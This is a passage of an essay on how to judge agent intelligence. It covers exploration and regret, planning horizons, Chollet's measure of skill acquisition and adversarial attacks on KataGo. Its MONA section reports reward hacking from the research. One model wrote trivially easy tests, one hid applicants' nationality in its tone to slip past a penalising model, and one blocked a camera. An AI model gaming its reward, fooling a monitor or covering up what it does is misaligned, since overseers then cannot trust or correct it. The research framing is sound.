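A sensible agent abandons some experiments without being sure they would fail. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always earns half a unit. The second earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 unit from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9. On a scale where always taking the half unit is worth 0.5, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should try it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the better reward will never come rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop trying. If the better reward becomes available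 at step 200, the agent will miss it and have a large regret in hindsight, even though stopping was right given what it knew.

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. They tested it in a simulated grid of 100 cells that contained rewards and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, although it handed over control in only about 7 per cent of steps. The researchers compare Mentee's approach to parents letting children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

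The theorem is a good reason not to demand that an agent succeed in every conceivable environment. It is a weaker reason to distrust curiosity, because an agent that can rule out far-fetched environments doesn't have to try everything. For example, a child who knows a little physics doesn't have to test whether she can fly.

### An opponent who responds

An agent's regret also depends on what we compare its choices with. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent's opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move.

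A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. A player who always cooperates earns 300. The table compares each with the better of the two fixed strategies.

| | Total reward | Regret if the opponent's moves stay the same | Regret if the opponent can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

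The usual measure of regret in learning theory holds the opponent's moves fixed. A player who always defects has no regret against an opponent who cooperates once and then defects 99 times, because defecting is the best move in every round. A player who always cooperates has a regret of 200 against an opponent who cooperates 100 times, because defecting throughout would have earned 500. By this measure, the defector does better despite earning about a third as much as the cooperator.

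Arora and colleagues object that this comparison depends on an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the moves the player actually made while the player makes different ones. They add that a player can keep regret low by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad. They propose measuring *policy regret* instead, which compares the player's result with the result another sequence of moves would have produced if the opponent had responded to it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of the usual measure when the opponent adapts.

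Step 2 of the argument from regret, that a better outcome was "available", has the same ambiguity. In each round after the first, the defector had no better move, given what the opponent did in that round. But a much better outcome was available to someone who played differently from the start.

A player can learn this from experience if the opponent has a limited memory. In Arora and colleagues' method, the player repeats each move for a whole block of rounds and learns only from the block's average. If a player switches between cooperating and defecting in blocks of one round, each defection earns 5 and each cooperation nothing, so defecting looks better. With blocks of ten rounds, a block of defection earns 14 and a block of cooperation 27. Blocks of at least four rounds are long enough to show that cooperation earns more. For a fixed set of moves, Arora and colleagues prove that the method's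 policy regret grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds to the power of two thirds. Leaving constants aside, that bound is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

### Looking less far ahead

A player who considers only the current round does badly against tit-for-tat. But looking further ahead helps only up to a point. Suppose the owner of an empty battery can fill or empty it within an hour, without losses. Electricity costs 30 at noon, 50 in the evening and 5 at night. The owner should buy at noon, sell in the evening and refill at night. Tomorrow's prices can't change what she should do at noon, because she will start tomorrow with a full battery whether or not she buys then.

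*How long is long enough?* (2024) calls a planning period a forecast horizon if nothing that happens after it could change the best decision now. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines a similar limit on look-ahead, beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. A battery owner who plans up to that limit earns as much as one who plans indefinitely far ahead, and spends less time planning. A short horizon therefore counts against an agent only if it is too short for the task.

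Looking too far ahead can also make results worse. If each step of a prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, and one error makes every later step wrong, a prediction is right 59 per cent of the time at five steps ahead and only 12 per cent at twenty. An agent that trusts the longer prediction may give up a reliable reward for one that doesn't exist.

*HaM-World* (2026) tested a program that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. After training the program, the researchers varied only how many steps ahead it planned on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. With a horizon of 20, performance on three of them was between 9 and 86 per cent lower than with the program's normal horizon of 6, and planning took three to five times as long. The researchers attribute the lower performance to accumulating errors, but some of it may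 have occurred because the program's search effort didn't grow with the number of possible plans. The program could also manage with a short horizon because it observed the real situation after every step and planned again.

Another danger is that an agent learns its model from too little experience. With four possible moves at each step, there are 64 plans of three moves and over a million plans of ten. The more plans an agent compares, the more likely one is to look best only because of accidents in its data. This is a form of overfitting, or learning the quirks of past data instead of a pattern that will continue. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Jiang and colleagues' *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* for studying short-sighted planning as a way to prevent overfitting.

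Foresight can still be useful despite these findings. An agent that knew exactly how unreliable its predictions were could look twenty steps ahead and give the distant steps little weight. Cutting off the horizon is a cruder way to discount unreliable predictions. An agent that limits its horizon because it knows its model is poor shows good judgement, and people who judge intelligence by foresight should accept that.

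*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent with a limited horizon can eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but leaves open whether a more far-sighted agent can do the same.

### Short-sighted on purpose

Farquhar and his co-authors at Google DeepMind make AI systems short-sighted for a different reason. Developers often train a system by rewarding it for good results, and the system may find ways to earn the reward that they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of these tricks take several steps, and the early steps prepare for later ones. A system that learns only from the immediate reward has no incentive to prepare such a trick.

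Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. Under MONA, the system learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action, as if the discount factor were 0. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The system can then carry out long plans, but it learns only those that make sense to the overseer.

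This resembles the earlier example of an agent stuck at a position worth 5 because it would have to pass through one worth 4 to reach one worth 9. If the overseer adds 3 units of approval for moving to the lower position, that move is worth 7, and even a completely short-sighted agent makes it. The agent then follows what Elster called an indirect strategy, but the overseer supplies the foresight.

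In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

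In the second experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the first model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the same finances more critically when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not affect its performance.

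In the third experiment, the researchers varied the agent's horizon. The agent moved boxes in a small simulated grid and earned 1 unit for pushing a box into a hole, but a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single box, as the researchers intended, provided the overseer's guidance was accurate. When the guidance was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. Even with very poor guidance, some middle horizon gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

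Whether MONA works depends on how the overseer judges an action. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what happened after the action, the hidden messages came back. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Nor can a system trained with MONA learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like one by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

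Which kind of training produced the more intelligent system depends on the goal we judge it by. The systems with ordinary training were better at getting the reward they had been trained to pursue, so they rank higher if we measure means-end skill by that reward, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. In the programming task, the short-sighted system was better at what the developers wanted. Neither result supports the claim that a short horizon always makes a system worse. MONA also doesn't show that a system can do without foresight, because the overseer supplies it. Without the overseer's help, the system would have only whatever foresight it had already learned.

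### Skill and how an agent acquires it

A narrow agent can likewise rely on the intelligence of whoever built it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can produce skill at almost any single task by building in knowledge of the task or providing unlimited practice. He imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response, and uses the response from the stored situation most like the current one. With enough examples it could play very well, but it would not be able to play a different game.

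Chollet therefore identifies intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full definition is technical, but for a single task it has roughly the form

skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

The difficulty of generalising is higher when a good solution has to differ more from the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task where this difficulty is 0.5, and both start with built-in knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1. The other needs 0.9 and scores 0.4. They play equally well, but the first is two and a half times as intelligent by this measure. (The numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system.)

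This explains why we treat people and machines differently. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet's example from video games is OpenAI Five, which practised Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

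Chollet also holds that human intelligence is fairly specialised. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. He therefore thinks we can measure intelligence only over a chosen range of tasks, and that the choice is subjective. On his view, narrowness is a matter of degree, and a system may be intelligent within a small range.

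On his account, we learn little about the stamp collector's intelligence from knowing that he does only one thing. He may be a quick learner who could have mastered law or medicine, or he may have needed all thirty years to become competent at stamps. He would be less intelligent if he couldn't learn anything else, but not merely because his goal is narrow.

Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition. He says we might also want to include other kinds of efficiency, such as how much risk a system takes while learning. Counting risk would favour Mentee over the agents that explored until they fell into traps.

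His own test consists of puzzles with coloured grids, each with a new rule that the solver has to work out from about three examples. By his standard, we can learn little about a system's intelligence from even a high score unless we also know how much built-in knowledge and practice contributed to it.

### Champions that lose to bad players

Experiments with the Go program KataGo between 2022 and 2024 show how narrow a skill can be even within a single game. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to play only against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first of these opponents tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all, and the researchers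 could block it with a simple rule.

They then trained an opponent against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and miss that the ring was about to be captured. This opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, so looking further ahead did not remove the weakness. The opponents the researchers trained were otherwise poor players that lost to human amateurs. Human experts could also learn the ring strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

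In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun to include ring positions in its training, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 92 per cent of games with a slightly different form of the attack. The researchers next trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds against successively newer attackers. A new attacker then beat it in 81 per cent of games, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, although the defender was harder to beat when it searched more. Finally, they trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and it had the same weakness. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never encounter the positions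 that would expose its mistakes.

KataGo's defeats count against it even by the standard of means-end skill, because its goal was to win and it missed moves that would have saved its stones. But the defeats don't show that a broader system would be safe from such tricks. People fall for tricks, and Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

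People and programs differ more clearly in how they learn from such defeats. According to Tseng and colleagues, people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and humans find the variants no harder to handle. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost when the ring had a different size or shape. By Chollet's measure, a novice who understands the explanation is better than KataGo at acquiring this skill, although KataGo would win almost any ordinary game between them. KataGo's single goal doesn't explain this failure, because an agent whose only goal was to win at Go would benefit from learning to protect its stones.
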